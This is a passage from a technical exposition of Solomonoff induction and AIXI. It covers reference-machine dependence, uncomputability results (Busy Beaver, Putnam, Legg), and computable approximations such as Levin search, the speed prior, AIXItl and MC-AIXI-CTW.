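Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for a neutral machine and propose that the machine should depend on who is making the prediction. They observe that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives short codes to whatever is likely under the distribution. They measure how accessible a piece of information is, instead of how simple it is, by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The full text of *Hamlet* is one instruction for retrieving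 the play. A compressed file is shorter, for someone with the software to open it, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still, for someone with an internet connection. For a reader who knows the play by heart, "Text of Hamlet" is enough.

A predictor's information vantage point is everything it can look up. Formally, the reference machine gets an extra tape, q, which holds all of this information, perhaps a copy of the web and of every disk the predictor can read. The new mixture M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program consists of coin tosses and it can consult q. If q contains an interpreter for another programming language, a short program can find and run it, so someone who prefers that language no longer has to argue about the reference machine.

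The sharper regret bound of Ebtekar and colleagues, which counts only what a rival's code reveals about the data, now takes the following form. For a rival predictor μ_p with code p, and up to a constant,

log₂ μ_p(x) − log₂ M^q(x) ≤ log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x)

Here M^(p,q) is the mixture with access to both p and q, so the right side is the number of bits that the mixture with access to q alone would save on the data x if it could also read the rival's code p. The proof again uses dominance, because a mixture that can read p includes the rival among its hypotheses. If the data contain *Hamlet* and the rival has stored the play, ordinary Solomonoff induction may lose hundreds of thousands of bits to the rival. If q also contains the play, the mixture with access to q loses only the length of the instruction that finds it there.

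Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that nobody can manufacture such an advantage. A 1,000-bit program, even one that uses random numbers, produces a rival with, on average, at most about 1,000 bits of information about the data beyond what q provides. The useful information an engineer can build into a system is therefore limited to what she knows.

For prediction, this is the best available way to choose a machine. The choice still isn't neutral, since two people with different information should use different machines and will make different forecasts. The formula is also less compact than it looks, because the one symbol that M^q adds to M may stand for the whole web. And the bound applies only to predictions of a given sequence, so it doesn't help an agent whose prior keeps it from pulling the better lever.

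### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg's objections go beyond the choice of machine. He argues that the proofs of Solomonoff induction's success rely only on dominance, although people often present it as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. He cites a theorem that several definitions produce the same class of predictors. One feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine. Another uses a different random source, such as a biased coin, so that a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone. A third takes a weighted sum of hypotheses, with any positive weights that a computer can calculate. All three give the same guarantees, although only the first weights programs by length alone.

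Favoring short programs still has a real advantage. Weights over infinitely many hypotheses must eventually shrink, but the weights 2^(−K) always stay above a fixed fraction of the weights in any other computable scheme. This is dominance again, applied to weightings instead of hypotheses, and it has the same limitation. The fraction depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the other scheme, and that length depends on the machine.

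Sterkenburg also asks what it could mean for a practical method to approximate Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine whose first hypothesis is that predictor, and then limit the computation so that it never reaches the second. The predictor then counts as an approximation. So calling a system an approximation of Solomonoff induction means little unless one specifies the machine, and Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a particular machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He regards the advice to approximate the ideal as hardly more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. The next section discusses a related dilemma that Sven Neth raises about computable approximations.

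Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning, and they ask other researchers who appeal to it "relative to what, and why". Their own answer is that simplicity is relative to whatever information the predictor has. This explains why someone should use the information at hand, but it does not show that the world is simple, so I would not call it a vindication of Occam's razor. It does answer Sterkenburg's complaint that the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. His point about approximations still holds, since the guarantee applies to M^q, which no computer can run.

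### What plays the machine's part in real systems

Every real learning system has something that plays the role of the reference machine. In a neural network, the first candidate is the architecture, the pattern of calculations that stays fixed while training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it can learn a shape in one corner and recognise it in another. A network without this constraint has to learn the shape separately in each place. In terms of program length, the convolutional architecture gives a short code to rules that ignore position. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks, so the trend is towards machines that favour fewer particular rules in advance.

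A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces the model reads, also matters. If it cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567. The last group has one digit in the first number and three in the second, so the groups don't line up for addition. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 234 and 567 for the second, which do line up. Both tokenizers preserve all the information, but the rule for adding is shorter with the one that cuts from the right, just as "all ones" was shorter on one machine than on the other.

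Pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, probably matters far more than either. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained model's reference machine consists of common computing operations, while a pretrained model's can include the training data or the weights that represent them. A user's prompt then resembles a short program that runs on this machine. A few words can be enough to make the model continue a famous speech or write in French, because the weights already encode the speech and the language.

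The invariance theorem applies to this machine too, but the constant is very large. The prompt is short only because the machine already contains what the model learned. A translator that let a bare universal machine run the same prompts would have to include the model's weights, a compressed form of them, or the training data and instructions for learning from it. Uncompressed, 10 billion weights of 16 bits each take up 160 billion bits.

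## Why the ideal cannot be computed

Choosing a reference machine fixes the value of M for every string, but no program can compute those values to arbitrary precision, because the halting problem is undecidable. M's predictions are harder to compute than M itself, and AIXI's actions are harder still.

### A ratio of two rising totals

M(x) can be approximated from below in the same way as the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts, except that each program's weight is added to the total when the program finishes printing x, not when it halts.

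A forecast is M(x1) divided by M(x), both of which are totals of this kind. Suppose the programs that have printed x so far weigh 2/32 together, and half of that weight belongs to programs that print a 1 next. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1/2. Next, a 3-bit program, which weighs 4/32, finishes printing x and then prints a 0, so the estimate drops to 1/6. Much later, a 2-bit program, which weighs 8/32, prints x and then a 1, and the estimate rises to 9/14, or about 0.64. The estimates eventually settle, but they can move in either direction before they do, so the forecast is only limit-computable.

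### Machines with five states

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows that even short programs can produce such surprises.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. It has a few internal states, and for each state and each symbol it might read, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Radó asked for S(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops, ignoring machines that never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines, because any machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever.

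The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. For five states, a 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a machine that stops after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870. Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. The proof came in 2024, 62 years after Radó posed the question, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

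A computer can easily run one machine for 47 million steps, but it was hard to prove that every other five-state machine either stops by then or never stops. There are about 16.7 trillion possible instruction tables. An online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 cut them to 181,385,789 by filling in each table entry only when the machine first reaches it, and by counting machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. The group then wrote "deciders", programs that each recognise some family of endless behaviour. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting situation, that the machine cannot leave, and that contains no situation in which it stops.

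The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed separate proofs. One of these machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. A contributor known as mxdys put the full proof into a form that Coq, a proof-checking program, could verify.

With six states the difficulties already look mathematical. In the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on, each number is 1.5 times the previous one, rounded down. A six-state machine called Antihydra runs forever if and only if this sequence never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a probabilistic estimate, the chance that it ever stops is below 10 to the power −224,000,000, but nobody has been able to prove that it runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Larger machines encode famous problems.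 One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. One with 748 states stops only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so they cannot determine the value of S(748).

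Unresolved programs can change the forecast even when their weights are tiny, because the probability of the data shrinks as the data grow. The table of a five-state machine fits into about 44 bits, and a single 44-bit program weighs about one part in 18 trillion in Solomonoff's sum. Suppose that after 60 bits of data, the programs known to print them have a total weight of about 2^−60. If a 44-bit program that is still running eventually printed the same 60 bits, it would outweigh all the others by about 65,000 to one, and its next bit would practically decide the forecast. To be sure of the forecast, one would have to know what every program of up to about 60 bits eventually does.

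### Putnam's argument

No shortcut can get around this limit. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no method of inductive reasoning that a computer can carry out will eventually detect every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down formal rules for such reasoning.

For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p never learns to predict. A program can generate it one bit at a time by computing the probabilities p assigns to the next bit, given the bits so far, and printing the less likely bit, or a 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because p is. Yet p never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, while a program only slightly longer than p predicts the whole sequence perfectly.

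Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. We can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. This brings it back to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The sequence continues as 010101…, and Laplace's rule predicts this simple pattern no better than coin-tossing. Adding the pattern to the rule's hypotheses fixes this failure, but the same construction gives a sequence that defeats the new predictor.

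Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that M is not computable. If it were, some program would print the sequence that always goes against M's forecast. Suppose the program is 500 bits long. By dominance, M would give the sequence a probability of at least 2^−500 however long it grew. But this probability at least halves with every bit, so after 501 bits it is at most 2^−501, which is a contradiction.

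Sterkenburg gives a variant showing that no program can even approximate M's forecasts from below. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates that converge to the probability M gives to a 1. Another program could then search through longer and longer runs of 1s until it found one after which an estimate passed one half. It would print that run followed by a 0, and repeat the search from there. Each search succeeds, because M's probability for another 1 would approach one if the 1s went on forever. The resulting sequence is computable and has infinitely many 0s, each at a point where M favours a 1. This contradicts Solomonoff's theorem that M's forecasts converge on every computable sequence. The estimates must never fall, since otherwise one that had passed one half might drop back below it.

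Giving the predictor a halting oracle doesn't help. Sterkenburg points out that a program with the same oracle can run the same construction, so a universal predictor always lies beyond the class it is universal for. He also considers forecasting with a method that is only limit-computable, which requires stopping the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. A computer couldn't carry out a stopping decision that no program can make.

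### Grades for M and AIXI

Some versions of the ideal are further from being computable than others. The table gives the results of Leike and Hutter's two 2015 papers on the subject, for an agent whose life has no fixed end. "Within a tolerance" means that the agent's expected reward is at most a chosen amount below the best possible.

| Quantity | Grade |
|---|---|
| M(x) | approximable from below |
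| M's probability for the next bit | limit-computable |
| Normalised M | limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | beyond limit-computable, for some reference machines |
| Best actions in a known computable environment | limit-computable; computable within a tolerance |
| AIXI, original definition | beyond limit-computable, even within a tolerance |
| AIXI, revised definition, within a tolerance | limit-computable |

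The probabilities that M assigns add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Removing those programs to repair M would make it even harder to compute. To know that a program prints forever, one has to know that it will print every later bit, and each bit is a separate halting question.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, trace AIXI's extra difficulty to two causes. One is that actions can tie. Suppose levers L and R have exactly the same value. The estimates of both values converge, but the lead may keep changing, so a program that always outputs the current leader may switch forever. Either lever would be optimal, but no program can recognize ties in general. Allowing a small error in value removes this problem, because the program can then stay with one lever until the other is clearly ahead.

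The other cause is that Hutter's original formula for an agent with an unlimited life counts rewards only along futures that never end. In the earlier example, an action gives a reward of 2 but each time carries an even chance that no further percept arrives. An agent that always takes this action will certainly stop receiving percepts eventually, so the original formula gives that policy a value of zero. Knowing the value of a reward today therefore requires knowing whether the environment's program will keep producing percepts forever. Leike and Hutter replace the formula with one that weights each reward by the probability of reaching it, which gives a value of 2/3 in that example.

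Leike and Hutter had set limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal. AIXI meets it only with the revised formula and a tolerance. The main obstacle is having to weigh all programs at once. Planning is less of a problem, since the row for a known environment shows that an agent that knows a computable environment can plan within any tolerance. They also construct a limit-computable variant of BayesExp, the agent that explores until its average shortfall vanishes. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, has a chapter on computability.

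### Powerful predictors are long

Every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that every short computable predictor fails even on some sequence that is not very complicated.

Legg's predictors guess the next bit of a sequence without giving probabilities, and they have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

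At first sight the hope looks reasonable, because a short predictor can learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. Now take any predictor p and apply Putnam's construction to get a sequence on which p guesses wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only p itself and a short routine that flips p's guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the routine and does not depend on p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. So

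K(p) > n − c

Legg also shows that predictors of about this length exist. Let n be 1,000, and let h be the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that go on printing forever. The predictor has h built in. To guess the bit after the first k, it runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Once k is large enough, those h programs are exactly the ones that print forever, and any of them that prints something other than the data has already disagreed with it. The number h makes up almost all of the predictor's length, since writing it down takes about 1,001 bits, marking where it ends takes about 20 more, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

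The formula for M is short, and M learns every computable sequence, but a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n needs a program whose length grows in step with n. Learning everything that a one-megabyte program can print, for example, takes a predictor of about a megabyte. So no short program can learn everything M learns. The formula can be short because it refers to all programs without having to determine which of them keep printing, whereas a computable predictor has to carry that information in its code. Legg notes that the same holds for agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

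His other theorem limits what can be proved about predictors. Suppose a set of axioms and a proof-checker take 1,000 bits to write. A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 5,000 bits, then print that predictor. The program needs only about 20 bits more than the axioms and the checker, to specify the number 5,000, so the predictor it prints has a complexity of at most about 1,020 bits. But any predictor with this ability has a complexity of at least 5,000 bits, less a constant. Unless the constant is enormous, the search never succeeds, so no such proof exists.

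Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits. Beyond it, capable predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular one is capable. This includes the predictor with h built in, because nobody can prove which value of h is right. Legg concludes that the search for very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

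### What Legg's theorems demand

Both theorems require success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including the one built from the predictor's own code. A result in Legg's paper shows that a fixed, short predictor can succeed if the sequences only have to be computable within a generous time limit. After n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one in a fixed order that agrees with the data. It learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all n from some point on. By the hundredth bit this allows about 10^30 steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine that takes a billion billion steps per second. An even faster-growing limit also works. So the sequences that force a predictor to be long are ones that no physical machine could print very far.

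One short program can eventually predict correctly every sequence that an actual computer could generate. Legg therefore calls eventually learning such sequences trivial if the predictor has unlimited resources. In practice the predictor would be useless, because at the hundredth bit it would have to run more than 10^30 programs for more than 10^30 steps each. It may also make an enormous number of mistakes before its predictions become consistently correct.

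Limiting the predictor's time brings the difficulty back, because any fast predictor fails on some sequence that can be generated almost as fast. If a predictor takes a second to guess each bit, a program can run the predictor for that second and then output the opposite bit, which takes almost no extra time. Legg points out that his theorem on program length extends to measures of complexity that also count time or memory, as long as flipping a bit adds little to the complexity.

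Producing such a sequence takes an opponent with a copy of the predictor. For example, someone who plays matching pennies against a program and has its code can win every round. Most of what a learner meets, including the weather, does not work like that, so these worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary performance. A realistic theory would have to limit both the predictor's resources and the sequences, and account for how quickly the predictor learns. Legg expected such a theory to be much harder to analyse. His theorems show that no short runnable program can predict every sequence that M can, but they leave open how well a short program can do on real-world data. The time-bounded algorithms in the next section are attempts to find out.

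### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its forecasts depend on the reference machine and that no computer can carry it out. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that the forecasts of different machines converge as data accumulate, and the second by saying that computers can approximate the method. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies are incompatible.

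Two reasoners who see the same data can each be certain that they will converge only if they agree on which possibilities have probability zero. Any two universal mixtures agree on this, because each dominates the other. Computable approximations may disagree. By Putnam's argument, each one gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Nothing then guarantees that the two will converge.

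Suppose one predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin and 1/2 to endless 0s. If the first 20 bits are all 0s, the second predictor is almost certain that no 1 will ever appear, while the first still gives that possibility probability zero. Further 0s make the second more certain and leave the first unchanged, so their disagreement grows. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives a positive probability to shared evidence pushing the two towards complete disagreement.

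Real approximations would contain far more hypotheses than these two predictors, but the argument doesn't depend on how many there are. It applies to approximations of M on two different machines, and equally to two ways of approximating M on the same machine. Approximations that rule out exactly the same sequences would converge, but accepting only those would be an assumption about the world of the kind that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. So a defender of the method who relies on convergence has to accept that no person or machine can use it, and if they rely on approximations instead, the choice of machine may matter forever.

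A defender might answer that M's probabilities are her real beliefs and that she uses the approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that anyone can hold such beliefs, since it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. He adds that his argument does not undermine the position of subjective Bayesians, who treat a prior as an expression of personal assumptions and accept lasting disagreement.

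Despite this dilemma, the regret bound still holds for the predictors an approximation contains. On any data, a computable mixture of a million predictors loses at most a fixed number of bits more than the best of them, so two mixtures that share a good predictor will both do nearly as well as it does. But the guarantee no longer covers every computable pattern. Sterkenburg considers that coverage the one property that set the ideal apart, so he doubts that the ideal can guide the choice of approximation.

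Solomonoff thought in 1997 that his method could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" despite being uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues similarly hope that their idealised agents may set a gold standard for learning among many agents. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that an unreachable ideal can be valuable. Engineers, for instance, judge heat engines by a maximum efficiency that no engine attains. This maximum is useful because a simple formula gives its value.

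We can sometimes prove that a predictor is much worse than M, but we cannot in general prove that it is close to M. Suppose a predictor has lost 15,000 bits on some data, and somebody finds a 10,000-bit program that prints the same data. M's loss on the data is then at most 10,000 bits, so the predictor has lost at least 5,000 bits more than the ideal. If nobody finds such a program, the predictor may be close to the ideal or very far from it, and no general method can determine which.

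## Computable versions and what they cost

A computer can get around the halting problem by limiting how long it runs each program. Unlike M and AIXI, the resulting algorithms can be written as short programs that run on an ordinary computer, but most are far too slow to use. This work also produced one practical agent, though it replaces programs with much simpler models.

### Levin search

Levin search is for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, it can be very hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a given 600-digit number, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The search runs all programs side by side, giving a program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the steps, and checks everything they print. It stops at the first correct answer.

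If a program p would find and check the answer in t steps, the search ends after at most 2^(length(p)) × t steps, even though nobody knew in advance that p was the right program. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that is simple enough to do by hand. It runs one step of one program at a time, taking the programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on.

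The factor 2^(length(p)) does not change as the numbers to be factored get longer, so Levin search is slower than the best method by at most a constant factor. Theorists call it optimal for this reason. But the constant can be enormous. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), and a machine that takes 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. If the right program had only 50 bits and needed 1,000 steps, the search would take about a second.

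*The program is still there* (2026) restates Levin's result using a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print x, where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. One more bit of program therefore adds as much to the total as doubling the running time. Levin search finds x in roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. Kt is computable, although K is not. Once some program has printed x with a total of 30, only programs with a total below 30 can do better. There are finitely many of them, and the search can abandon each one after a known number of steps.

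Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, objects that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors "completely". He infers from human success that people must have "some quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". Such an algorithm would be a compact core of intelligence, but his theorem doesn't show that one exists, because it establishes universality without practical efficiency.

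### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search does not help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it, as with multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices). Hutter's algorithm needs only a correct program p* for the problem, which can be as slow as you like. It divides the machine's time among three processes:

- One process gets 10 per cent. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for one that shows that some program p always gives the same result as p* and finishes within some time limit t_p. It puts each such program on a list with its limit.
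- Another 10 per cent goes to calculating these limits for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far. It runs for 1 step, then 2, then 4, starting again each time with whichever program is now the best. When a run finishes, the algorithm prints the result.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

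5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

Repeated restarts slow the algorithm by at most a factor of 4, and running on only 80 per cent of the machine raises this to 5. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes some multiple of n^2.81. If there is a method that takes a multiple of n² log n steps, and a proof that it is correct and this fast, Hutter's algorithm matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

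The constants c_p and d_p make the algorithm useless in practice. Hutter estimates c_p at about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even a very short proof of 1,000 bits gives about 10^309 steps. A machine that had taken 10^18 steps a second since the universe began would have taken fewer than 10^36. The constant d_p grows as 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit. Hutter calls his paper a warning about the notation that computer scientists use to leave such constants out.

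He also shows that, among the programs that provably solve a problem, one of the fastest is also one of the shortest, up to constants. A longer program can save only a finite number of steps, because the short search program would eventually find the longer one and run it, but that number can be 10^309. Much of the length of practical software therefore substitutes for search, because it contains information that the short program would need all those steps to rediscover.

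All these figures are upper limits. *The program is still there* points out that Hutter's bound does not show that every method needs that much computation.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, applied the same penalty on time to prediction. His speed prior of 2002 gives less weight to programs that are slow as well as to those that are long. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it alongside a variant of their own:

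S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

The sum runs over the same programs as the sum for M, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the data in a million steps and a 30-bit program does it in 100. M gives the short program about 1,000 times as much weight as the fast one, while S_Kt gives the fast one about ten times as much as the short one. Schmidhuber's original prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the same sum with each program's length counted twice.

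Programs that need more than t steps to print x contribute less than 1/t to S_Kt(x) in total. An algorithm can therefore stop at some point with a known bound on the error, which is impossible with M.

S_Kt is only slightly less accurate than M. If a 1,000-bit program prints n bits in n² steps, the log loss of S_Kt is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n. After a million bits that bound is 1,040, compared with 1,000 for M. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program's running time grows as any fixed power of n, the number of wrong guesses S_Kt makes on its output grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. The same predictor works for every power. They also prove that for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate this quickly, the extra loss per prediction, compared with a predictor that knows the source, shrinks to zero.

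S_Kt takes much more computation than Schmidhuber's prior, which penalises length more heavily. Very long programs that run quickly can still contribute to S_Kt, so the method that Filan and colleagues give has to examine an enormous number of them. For a typical string of ten bits, it takes more than 2^1000 steps. Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data at worst, and far less on sequences that a fast program generates. But Filan and colleagues could not prove that Schmidhuber's prior predicts well for random sources, and they leave the question open.

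S_Kt is not computable in polynomial time, meaning that no fixed power of n bounds its running time. If it were, Putnam's construction would generate a sequence that defeats S_Kt in polynomial time, but S_Kt learns every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable agent that does as well, in a certain sense, as any policy of up to l bits that takes at most t steps per action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he first considers an agent that keeps AIXI's formula and limits only the environments in its mixture to l bits and t steps. This agent would still plan by exhaustive search. In chess, it would beat only exhaustive searchers that had far less time, and he notes that exhaustive searchers play very badly in any reasonable time.

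He therefore searches through policies instead of environments. Each policy outputs an action and a rating, which is its own estimate of the reward it will earn on average under the mixture ξ. Choosing the policy with the highest rating would reward boasting, so Hutter admits only policies with a proof that their ratings are never too high. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Generate every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a third limit that the designer chooses, and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind.
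2. Discard any policy that is longer than l bits.
3. At each turn, run every remaining policy for at most t steps. A policy that has not answered by then gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating.

Policies with safe ratings exist because AIXI's values can be approximated from below and a policy can report any estimate it reaches along the way. With larger limits, such policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI.

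AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers policies of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It first searches once through 2^(l_P) strings, where l_P is the maximum proof length, and then takes about 2^l × t steps to choose each action. With l = 100 and t = 1, each action would take about 40,000 years on a machine that runs 10^18 steps per second. A 100-bit policy is also very unlikely to be long enough to encode the rules of chess.

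According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, the guarantee is also limited to policies that have a short enough proof. Suppose policy A would earn 0.9 but has a proof only that it will earn at least 0.1, while policy B would earn 0.3 and has a proof of that. AIXItl follows B. It might therefore pass over a trained neural network that plays very well in favour of a mediocre policy that is easier to analyse.

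### How short programs fit with Legg's theorem

AIXItl has a short program. Its code is the same whatever its time and length limits, and a limit such as 10^15 takes only a few dozen bits to write. A predictor could work the same way, running every program of up to n bits for t steps and following one that matches the data. But Legg proved that a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be about n bits long.

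The two facts are compatible because a t with a short description is too small. Let T be a number of steps by which every program of up to 1,000 bits that ever stops has stopped. For machines with five states, the Busy Beaver value of 47,176,870 is such a number. Given T, one can run all programs of up to 1,000 bits for T steps, collect the outputs of those that stop, and print the first string missing from the collection.

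This procedure is itself a program that stops, made up of a description of T, about 20 bits for the number 1,000, and a fixed routine of c bits. It prints something that no program of up to 1,000 bits prints, so it must be longer than 1,000 bits. The description of T therefore takes more than about 980 − c bits.

No T with a short description is large enough, including 10^15 and 10^(10^15). About n bits are also enough to specify T, because one can compute it from the number of programs that eventually stop, a count like the h built into Legg's predictor.

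Legg's sequences are infinite, so a predictor's time limit has to grow with the data, and the rule for its growth replaces T. The short predictor in the previous section allows each program 2^(n+1) steps after n bits. It fails to predict the sequence that contradicts it because generating that sequence takes more steps than this limit allows.

A short runnable program can consider all programs of up to n bits if it stops running the slow ones. A predictor needs the extra n bits only if it must not miss any of these programs.

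### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent built from AIXI's formula that could learn simple games on a workstation. AIXI's mixture of all programs and its search through all futures are both impossible to compute, so the agent replaces them with context tree weighting and Monte Carlo sampling, respectively. It is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after these two methods.

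A context tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. One tree might use only the last bit if it was a 0, but also the bit before that if it was a 1. For each case, the model counts how often a 0 and a 1 have followed. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of up to five bits, and each extra level roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting averages all their predictions, giving smaller trees more weight. Because the trees share their counts, the work per bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

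To plan, the agent uses this model to simulate a sample of possible futures. It tries promising actions more often, and its estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent had four actions and each percept took 24 bits, so there were up to 2^104 possible futures four steps ahead. While learning, it sampled 500 of them before each move.

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn eight smaller games and then measured its average reward over 5,000 turns. The table lists what the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level.

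| Game | Turns of experience | Simulated futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
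| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, one of two doors hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, which reveals the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair, hears the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before opening a door. Planning mattered most in this version. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with one that tried out each first move followed by random ones, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In most of the other games, the two planners did about equally well.

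MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two rival learning programs on every game in the comparison, but it learned very slowly by human standards. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and two actions, it needed five million turns to reach the best possible average reward against its opponent, 1/18 per round.

The Pac-Man game had by far the most possible states, about 10^60, and the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable.

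Like the ideal, the agent predicts with a weighted mixture that favours simple hypotheses. The dominance proof still works, so the agent predicts well whenever some context tree does. Its planner also gives value to information, as AIXI does in the lever game.

Unlike AIXI, the agent built by Veness and colleagues was not universal. In Pac-Man it could use at most the last 96 bits, less than four turns, so its hypotheses excluded any rule that depended on earlier events. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. It also could not explore the way AIXI does, because it planned only a few steps ahead, too few to show the benefit of most experiments. Instead, they made it act at random, almost all the time at first and then less and less often. Their argument that it eventually approaches the best average reward applies only to worlds in which no mistake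 is permanent.

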